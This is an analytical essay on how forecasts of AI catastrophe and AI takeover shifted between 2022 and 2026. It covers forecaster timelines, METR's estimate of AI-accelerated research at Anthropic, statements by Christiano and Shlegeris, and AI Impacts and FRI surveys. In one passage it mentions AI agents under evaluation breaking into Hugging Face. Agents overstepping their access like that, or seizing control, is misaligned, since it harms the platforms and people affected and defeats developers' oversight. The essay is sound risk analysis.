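*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives full ranges of arrival dates, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. If that were the milestone that mattered for catastrophe, earlier arrival alone could have multiplied his risk figure for January 2027 by up to ten, but it could have at most doubled the one for November 2027 and raised the one for April 2030 by a ninth. Lifland's forecast reached 90% in 2070 and Halstead's in 2050, so earlier arrival could not have raised a by-2100 figure much for any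 of the three. It could have raised the figure slightly more if the milestone were AGI, which would come later than the Automated Coder.

The group made a much bigger revision in November, after METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

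Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute also drives progress and isn't growing any faster, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend about equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments, so labor would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra's best guess is that researchers now work about ten times as fast. If better AI speeds them up further, progress could accelerate very quickly.

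In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

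The move to earlier expected dates can't be drift, because three months without the milestone should, if anything, have pushed them slightly later. News that makes the expected dates earlier greatly changes a figure for 2028 but barely changes one for 2100.

The condition about a slowdown also matters much more at near dates. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within the next two years and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. A six-month pause would then cut the chance that it arrives within one year from 50% to 25%. If the conditional risk is 10%, the one-year catastrophe figure would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The by-2100 figure wouldn't change unless the pause made AGI safer. Two people who agree about the technology and its dangers can therefore give very different one-year figures because they disagree about whether companies or governments will intervene.

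Not everyone moved as far. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel (2026) hosted in late November, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. If both put the conditional risk at 10%, their catastrophe figures for that date would be over 5% and about 2%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so their disagreement about timing could make their figures for 2100 differ by a factor of two at most. They also disagreed about how well AIs much more capable than humans would treat us, which would affect their figures for both dates.

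### Did anyone's conditional risk change?

None of this shows that the forecasters raised their estimates of conditional risk, because the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are for capabilities. Lifland and colleagues do warn that companies "are not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. That is a judgment about conditional risk, but they don't put a number on it or say it has changed since August.

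In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published that day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, though it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This isn't an estimate of conditional risk either, because we can infer little about how dangerous AGI would be from the low risk of July's models.

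Cotra, who works at METR but not on the METR report, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She ranked it well above the July incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was evidence about how AI agents behave, and so about conditional risk, while the report was evidence about speed. Someone who mainly cares about the next few years can reasonably think the report matters more, because a change from "probably not this decade" to "possibly next year" can multiply a near-date figure many times.

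### Paul Christiano's one-year and three-year figures

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave some of the most alarming near-date figures that month. In lectures in Toronto, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge and no human could stop them. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and added that much of the risk lay beyond the next year.

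The following week he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that a hypothetical future risk had become a severe one even over the next 6–12 months. He put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow.

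Christiano's conditional risk should be calculated from his full-speed risk of "significantly more than" 10%, because the one third also assumes that developers don't slow down, whereas the 10% allows for a slowdown. Dividing the full-speed risk by one third gives a conditional risk significantly above 30%, if a takeover within the year would require superintelligence. This still excludes any takeover that would come after the year ends.

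A forecast that counts from the arrival of powerful AI doesn't change just because that AI is expected sooner, as Christiano's earlier figures show. In a 2023 post, he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. Moving the expected arrival of that AI from 2045 to 2028 changes neither number, unless he thinks that AI built sooner is more dangerous. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and explained in the comments that almost all of that risk came within ten years of building powerful AI. He said he would perhaps go to 50% if there were no policy effort to prevent a takeover.

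Someone who still held Christiano's 2023 views about danger, and had only shortened their timelines, could have said much the same things as he did in November 2026. Multiplying the old 22% by a one-third chance of superintelligence gives about 7% for the next year, which is more like 10% than 1%. Multiplying the old 50% by one third gives about 17%, which fits "significantly more than" 10%.

That doesn't prove that his conditional risk stayed the same. The calculation ignores the lag, and the old 22% allows for realistic efforts to prevent takeover, some of which might also delay superintelligence. The three-year figure may even be evidence of an increase. If he gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving within three years at full speed, a 50% chance of takeover implies a conditional risk of 62.5%, up from the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world with no policy effort. But racing ahead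 isn't quite the same as making no policy effort, and the 80% is only a guess at his view. In 2023 he warned readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, so a difference of 12.5 points is well within his usual variation.

His stated reasons are mostly about speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member cited METR's finding and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. But he also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a thief could use its methods to race ahead. That is a reason to raise conditional risk, because it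 makes slowing down, one of the main precautions, less likely to work. He didn't say how much this had changed his estimate, if at all.

### Buck Shlegeris's two figures

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave two figures in 2026 that seem comparable. In a comment on a survey of people working on existential risk, he put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. In November, responding to the AI Futures Project's update, he gave "maybe 20%" as the chance that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI would stop you from living normally, because you were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the full statement in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

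Shlegeris never said that the 35% risk was spread evenly over the ten years, and his November figure of 20% covers more than takeover. A war that disrupts everyone's life but leaves humans in charge would count toward the 20% but not the 35%. Spreading the 35% evenly gives about 4% a year. The 20% is almost five times as high, but this doesn't show that his estimate of the danger rose by that much.

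Very different beliefs could produce the 20%. Suppose Shlegeris's ten-year figure came from a 70% chance that sufficiently dangerous AI arrives and a 50% chance of takeover if it does. In November, he might have put the chance of arrival within a year at 25% and, given arrival, the chance of takeover at 50% and of severe disruption without takeover at 30%. That gives 20% with no change in the risk of takeover given arrival. He would also get 20% if he had raised that risk to 70% and put disruption without takeover at 10%, or if he had lowered the risk to 20%, kept disruption at 30% and put arrival within a year at 40%. The midpoint division and the arrival ceiling can't distinguish these cases, because both need two estimates of the same event by the same deadline.

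News coverage also made the comparison harder. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) attributed Shlegeris's 20% statement to Christiano and applied Christiano's coin flip to "the next year or so", when he had said three years. A reader relying on that article would think Christiano put the one-year takeover risk at about 50%, around five times what he told Patel.

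To find out whether Shlegeris's view of the danger had changed, someone would have to ask him again for the chance of takeover within ten years and the chance of takeover if sufficiently dangerous AI arrives in that time. Even then, the new ten-year window would end later than the old one, which could account for part of any change.

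## Did AI researchers see more danger when their timelines shortened by 13 years?

Judging by their answers, they didn't. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time it asked separately when AGI would arrive and how its arrival would turn out for humanity. The date by which the researchers' combined forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in all three surveys.

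### Who took part, and when they expected AGI

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its surveys. In 2023 it added four more venues. The 2016 counts below come from Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017), the 2022 counts from AI Impacts, and the 2023 counts and all the dates from Grace and colleagues.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
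|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of AGI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of AGI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |

AGI here means what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, assuming that science would continue without major disruption.

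The 13-year shift looks real, because forecasts moved by a similar amount under both of the survey's question styles. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which AGI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of AGI within a given number of years. The second style reliably produces later dates. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the 50% point was 29 years away for the first group and 46 for the second. In 2023 it was 17 and 34 years away, 12 years closer for both groups after about 14 months. If AI Impacts had used only one style in 2022 and only the other in 2023, it could have reported that AGI had come 29 years closer or moved five years further away, depending on which style it used first.

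The new venues don't explain the shift either. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, authors from the old and new venues gave AGI dates that differed by only about three months.

### The questions about danger

The "extremely bad" figure comes from the conditional question. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents assumed that AGI "will at some point exist" and divided 100% among five outcomes "in the long run", from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Someone whose only change of view is that they expect AGI sooner has no reason to change their answer.

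In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions that don't assume AGI will exist. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent ..." of humanity. The other replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third, which repeated the first with "within the next 100 years" at the end. Each respondent saw only one of the three.

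| Probability of | Median, 2022 → 2023 | Mean, 2022 → 2023 | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming AGI | 5% → 5% | 14% → 9% | 48% → 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% → 5% | 15.7% → 16.2% | 47% in 2023 |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 10% → 10% | 20.5% → 19.4% | 51% in 2023 |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% in 2023 | 14.4% in 2023 | 41% in 2023 |

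The extinction answers barely changed, but only 149 people answered the no-limit version in 2022, and their answers varied widely. The results are consistent with anything from a three-point fall to a four-point rise in the true mean.

On the conditional question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points, far too much to be sampling error. The mean on the no-limit extinction question didn't fall similarly, which counts against the explanation that researchers had become more optimistic about AGI. If their estimates of the danger had dropped by a third, that mean should have fallen from 15.7% to about 10%.

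Earlier arrival can't explain this mismatch. To offset a one-third fall in conditional risk, the probability that AGI ever arrives would have had to rise by more than half. That is impossible if it started above about 64%, and in the 2022 forecast the probability of arrival by 2100 was probably already higher than that.

The fall might also reflect who stayed to the end of the survey. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the conditional question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If less worried researchers tended to quit early in 2022, that year's answers would be too high. In the extreme case where all the missing respondents would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36% instead of 48%, and there would have been no fall. However, early quitting should have inflated the 2022 extinction answers too, which counts against this explanation.

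That leaves causes specific to the one question. AI Impacts says it changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which could have affected some answers more than others. This is only a guess, and the fall may have several causes. But none of these explanations suggests that researchers became more worried about AGI as their forecasts of its arrival moved 13 years earlier.

### What a by-2100 question would have shown

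AI Impacts never asked for the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, but we can estimate what consistent respondents would have said. Grace and colleagues plot the chance of AGI for each year up to 2100 but state only the years in which it reaches 10% and 50%. For the table below, we fit a log-normal curve, which rises quickly at first and then has a long tail, through those two points for each survey. We assume a 5% conditional risk for both surveys and no lag between AGI's arrival and catastrophe.

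| Horizon | Arrival, 2022 → 2023 | Catastrophe figure, 2022 → 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 30 years | 43% → 56% | 2.1% → 2.8% |
| AGI by 2100 | 71% → 80% | 3.5% → 4.0% |
| Full automation of labor by 2100 | 32% → 45% | 1.6% → 2.2% |

The by-2100 risk estimate rises by about an eighth, entirely because AI becomes more likely to arrive by then. The last row uses the other milestone, the automation of every occupation, whose 50% date moved from 2164 to 2116. If the risk depends on that milestone instead, the by-2100 estimate rises by about two fifths.

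The arrival probabilities are rough. A Weibull curve, which has a thinner tail, gives 79% and 91% for AGI by 2100, so the level is uncertain by about ten points, although the rise is similar. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that even the curves AI Impacts published depend on judgment calls about how to fit a distribution to each person's answers and how to combine them. Respondents who estimated probabilities of AGI gave them for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, so their numbers for 2100 are extrapolated. All respondents assumed that science would continue undisrupted, so the true arrival probabilities should be somewhat lower.

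Using means for conditional risk reverses the result. If the probability of arrival by 2100 is rounded to 70% in 2022 and 80% in 2023, mean conditional risks of 14% and 9% give by-2100 risks of 9.8% and 7.2%. The midpoint division gives an arrival effect of +1.15 points and a risk effect of −3.75 points. Multiplying averages is only an approximation, and the fall in the mean may be an artifact. Still, an analyst could use the same two surveys to report that by-2100 risk rose by half a point or fell by about two and a half points, depending on the average chosen.

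A half-point rise would probably be undetectable in real respondents' answers. Few people type 3.5% into a survey, and many who think the risk is 3.5% or 4% would enter 5% in both years. Rounding affects the mean less, but with a group as small as the 149 people in 2022, the mean's standard error would be almost two points.

Respondents would probably have paid attention to the deadline, though. Chance could explain the gap between the means of the no-limit and 100-year versions, but the shares giving 10% or more, 47% and 41%, differ by about two and a half standard errors. On the log-normal curve, the 2023 forecast gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving within 100 years. If AGI is certain to arrive eventually and all the danger comes from it, the limit should reduce the mean from 16.2% to about 13.7%, which is close to the actual mean of 14.4%. So a question with a nearer deadline would probably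 have picked up a large change in timelines, given enough respondents.

### What a steady 5% can hide

A median of 5% can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% as long as more than half of them say at least 5% and fewer than half say 10% or more. In 2022, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance or more. If slightly more had done so, the median would have doubled. In 2023 the share was 38%, and the median was still 5%.

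The extinction questions show the reverse, a small difference in answers that doubles the median. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the first version, where the median was 5%, and 51% did on the version about losing control, where the median was 10%. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The same thing happened in 2022, and Grace suggested that the only reason might be that different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in 2023, with many more respondents, the mean was also 3.2 points higher for the loss-of-control version, a difference of more than two and a half standard errors. Mentioning loss of control seems to make extinction sound more likely.

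Individual researchers may also have changed their minds in opposite directions. One might have decided that AGI in 2047 leaves too little time to make it safe, while another might have been reassured by how well chatbots follow instructions. AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, so the published results don't show how often this happened, but they do show that researchers disagreed about whether speed is dangerous. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. If researchers had reacted to earlier AGI in line with these preferences, those who wanted slower progress would have raised their estimates of conditional risk, those who wanted faster progress would have lowered theirs, and the median might well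 have stayed at 5%.

Other answers suggest that concern grew mainly when timelines were steady. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for AGI moved by only one year, but the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%, and the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved by 13 years, the share who wanted safety research given a higher priority rose by only two more points, and the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome stayed at 10%. Wanting more safety research isn't the same as thinking AGI is more dangerous, but if earlier dates were driving the concern, it should have grown more between 2022 and 2023 than between 2016 and 2022.

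The 5% also depends on the wording of the question. A separate team surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 and got a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Placing that result between the 2016 and 2022 surveys would make the estimated danger appear to fall by more than half and then recover. AI Impacts warns against such comparisons because the 2019 team reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of AGI.

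### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but still described its results as "coming soon" in a methods guide written after the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025. The latest published answers are therefore from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. They are good evidence of how researchers reacted to that year's progress, but the 2047 estimate is no longer a reliable guide to when researchers expect AGI.

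*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the no-limit extinction question before the event began. The mean among AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2%. Some of that difference could reflect AI progress in between. But the paper also points out that the audience had chosen to attend, that the question had an added parenthetical about AI development being "unimpeded", and that people picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of typing a number. Because of these differences, the two means can't show how much anyone's estimate has changed since 2023.

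## What explains the movement in forecasting panels from 2022 to 2026?

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two panels that include experts and superforecasters about AI catastrophe. The first took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The second, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has answered regular rounds of questions since the summer of 2025. Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%, while the experts' median fell from 12% to 5%. Expecting AGI sooner is enough to explain the superforecasters' rise. Changed timelines explain very little of the experts' fall, but the two groups of experts were so different that the fall isn't good evidence that experts became less worried.

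### The two sets of forecasts

In both years, a catastrophe meant an event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, so an AI takeover that killed few people wouldn't count.

In the 2022 tournament, participants argued in teams over four stages and competed for prizes. Rose Hadshar gives their median estimates of AI risk in a post written with the institute. To get forecasts of when AGI would arrive, the organizers asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that it existed. Hadshar gives those answers in a companion post.

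In 2026 the organizers asked about AGI in Wave 8 (April and May) and about catastrophe in Wave 9 (May and June). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% for AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' catastrophe medians below come from the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The superforecasters reportedly gave catastrophe a probability of 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Both waves closed before the Hugging Face break-in in July and the AI Futures Project's revisions in November.

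| | Superforecasters, 2022 → 2026 | Experts, 2022 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% → 0.1% | 0.35% → 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% → 0.88% | 5% → 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% → 2.4% | 12% → 5% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% → 80% | 87% → 80% |
| Implied conditional risk by 2100 | 2.8% → 3.0% | 13.8% → 6.3% |
| Arrival effect on the 2100 figure | +0.15 points | −0.7 points |
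| Risk effect on the 2100 figure | +0.12 points | −6.3 points |

The last three rows assume that all the risk comes from AGI, and the last two use the midpoint division.

The table also shows that the two groups disagree mostly about how dangerous AGI would be. In 2026 they gave AGI the same chance of arriving, so this disagreement fully explains why the experts' catastrophe figure was twice as high. It also explains most of the gap in 2022, when the experts' catastrophe figure was 5.6 times the superforecasters' but their arrival probability was only 1.2 times as high. Superforecasters doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions, but they don't seem to doubt that it will do serious harm. In Wave 9 they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and experts gave 62%.

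The 2022 teams argued about both factors, disputing whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any practical way to kill so many people. Skeptics pointed to the logistics, the millions of people in remote places and the defenses humans would put up. Those who gave higher estimates mentioned bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might only need to succeed once.

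### Why did the superforecasters' figure rise?

The superforecasters' arrival ceiling was 2.8%, so expecting AGI earlier could by itself have raised their figure to 2.4%. Their arrival probability would have had to rise from 80% to 84%. Because most people answer in round numbers, that difference means very little, and the resulting 0.12-point rise in their risk estimate is not evidence that superforecasters have come to see AGI as more dangerous.

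Within the century, superforecasters' timelines shortened considerably. In 2022 they gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050. In 2026 they gave it an 80% chance by 2100, with a median year of 2047, which implies a chance of about 40% by 2047. Their catastrophe estimates rose most for near dates, as expected from such a shift. The estimate for catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold, while the estimates for 2050 and 2100 rose by a fifth and an eighth. The tenfold rise came even though the time left until 2030 had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half. Superforecasters had given AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, so a rise to 10% would explain the tenfold increase with no change in conditional risk.

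The forecasters had good reason to expect AGI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Someone who underestimated progress that badly should probably shorten their timelines, but that doesn't mean they underestimated how dangerous AGI would be. The results also don't show which group to trust about danger, because accuracy on the resolved questions had no significant correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

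The by-2050 figure is harder to explain. The superforecasters' probability of AGI by then roughly doubled, so if conditional risk had stayed constant, their catastrophe figure would have risen from 0.73% to about 1.4%, but it reached only 0.88%. If we use 40% as the new arrival probability, the midpoint division gives an arrival effect of +0.56 points and a risk effect of −0.41. Superforecasters therefore seem to have become slightly more worried about AGI by the 2100 figures and a good deal less worried by the 2050 figures. Both could be true, but I think the discrepancy more likely comes from the AGI probabilities, which were taken from two quite different questions.

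### What counted as AGI

In Wave 8, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists. In 2022, Bostrom's judgment decided whether AGI had arrived, and he might not accept a system that is useless at physical work. If the 2026 definition is easier to meet, it raises the estimated probability of arrival, and dividing the risk estimate by that probability gives a lower conditional risk.

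A follow-up survey of the tournament's participants, run between November 2022 and February 2023, shows how much the definition of AGI can matter. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation by AI. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, a lower estimate despite the extra 20 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the follow-up, which should have raised the estimates if it had any effect. The definition may not account for the whole difference, because the follow-up had no prizes or teamwork and more people answered it.

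Suppose superforecasters in 2022 would have given the stricter kind of AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2100. Their conditional risk that year would then have been 7.1% instead of 2.8%. Compared with the 3% for 2026, that gives an arrival effect of +2.5 points and a risk effect of −2.3. An analyst would conclude that superforecasters had come to see AGI as much less dangerous and to expect it much sooner. The published change of 0.27 points fits this explanation and the one in the table equally well.

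Participants in the follow-up also answered a conditional question directly, though about extinction and not the deaths of 10% of humanity.

| AI extinction risk, follow-up participants | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Dividing the superforecasters' 0.225% by the 75% chance they gave to Bostrom affirming AGI yields a conditional risk of 0.3%, less than a third of the figure they gave when asked for it directly. For the AI experts, the same division yields 2.3%, but they answered 6%. The 2022 conditional risks of catastrophe, 2.8% and 13.8%, could well be too low by a similar factor.

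Part of this mismatch comes from using medians, and from taking them over different groups of people. At most 32 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, compared with 88 and 30 for AI catastrophe. But part of it may reflect a belief about timing. AGI that arrives by 2070 has at least thirty years to cause extinction before 2100, while AGI that arrives in 2095 has five. Superforecasters tripled their estimate when the deadline moved to 2200, so they apparently thought much of the danger would come long after AGI arrived. For someone with that view, moving AGI's arrival from 2070 to 2050 raises the by-2100 figure, even if AGI was already certain to arrive this century and is no more dangerous in any given year.

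### Why did the experts' figure fall?

If the experts' conditional risk had stayed at 13.8%, the drop in their arrival probability from 87% to 80% would have lowered their catastrophe figure from 12% to 11%. Using the 85% that experts of all kinds gave for AGI in 2022, instead of the 87% from five AI experts, makes almost no difference. Nearly all of the fall in the catastrophe figure must therefore come from lower conditional risk, a change in the experts surveyed, or a change in method.

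The 2022 tournament and LEAP drew on very different groups of experts. The tournament attracted people willing to spend months on threats to humanity. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. LEAP draws on a much wider group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of over 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists.

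An expert panel's forecasts depend heavily on who is on it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals. In the 2022 tournament, the five AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all 30 AI experts.

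The experts' estimates for catastrophe from any cause also suggest that the change came from who was on the panel. Their median by 2100 fell from 20% to 10%. If we treat the medians as though they could be subtracted, AI accounts for seven of those ten points, and other risks such as nuclear war and pandemics account for the remaining three. Participants in 2022 who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Replacing some of them with less worried people would lower the estimates for all these risks, whereas good news about AI safety would lower only the estimate for AI. This isn't conclusive, since the 20% may not come from the same experts as the 12% for AI, and the other risks may also have seemed to fall.

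The 5% median in AI Impacts' much larger 2022 survey is for a different event, but it also suggests that 12% was high for AI experts even then.

The superforecasters make a better comparison over time because both panels recruited at least some of them from the same series of geopolitical tournaments. But nobody has published how individuals who took part in both years changed their answers.

LEAP can track individuals across waves, and has done so for a question about AI's impact. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups therefore expected a bigger impact after nine months, but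 that impact could be good or bad, so the increase doesn't tell us how their estimates of danger changed. Asking the same people the Wave 9 catastrophe question again would show that change.

In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a panel that takes the median forecast of four leading language models. Its first median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, compared with 5% for the LEAP experts, but that gap could exist even if the danger did not change between June and September. Changes in membership will be a problem for this panel too. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, and the first four models' forecasts for catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When a new model replaces an old one, the median may jump without any news about AI risk.

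### The fivefold gap between slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, panelists also estimated the risk under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities of AI catastrophe.

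| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute calls the difference between 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. It doesn't follow that experts think AGI is five times as dangerous when progress is rapid. The rapid scenario has AGI arriving by 2030, more or less by definition, so the 10% is already conditional on AGI. Under slow progress AGI might not arrive by 2100, and the 2% includes those futures.

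If AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2100 in the slow world, and all the risk comes from AGI, the conditional risk there is 2% ÷ 70%, or 2.9%. The rapid world's 10% is 3.5 times that. The ratio depends on the arrival probability, which the panelists didn't give for each scenario.

| Chance of AGI by 2100 in the slow world | Conditional risk in the slow world | Rapid world's conditional risk, as a multiple |
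|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.9% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 4% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 1 |

In Wave 8, experts gave AGI an 80% chance overall of arriving by 2100. Since that average includes rapid futures in which arrival is nearly certain, the chance in the slow world should be below 80%, and the ratio below 4. Allowing for catastrophes without AGI raises the ratio. If the slow world has a 70% chance of AGI and a 1% risk without it, its conditional risk is 2.4% and the ratio is 4.1.

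Some of the remaining gap exists because AGI has longer to cause a catastrophe in the rapid world. The median expert's risk there is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half of it falls more than twenty years after AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI in the slow world, if it arrives, arrives in 2070 and is as dangerous in each year after arrival as it would have been in the rapid world. Based on the rapid world's figures, the risk over the thirty years to 2100 would be about 6%, made up of 5% for the first twenty years and 1% for the next ten. Multiplying by the 70% chance that AGI arrives gives a 4.2% risk by 2100 in the slow world.

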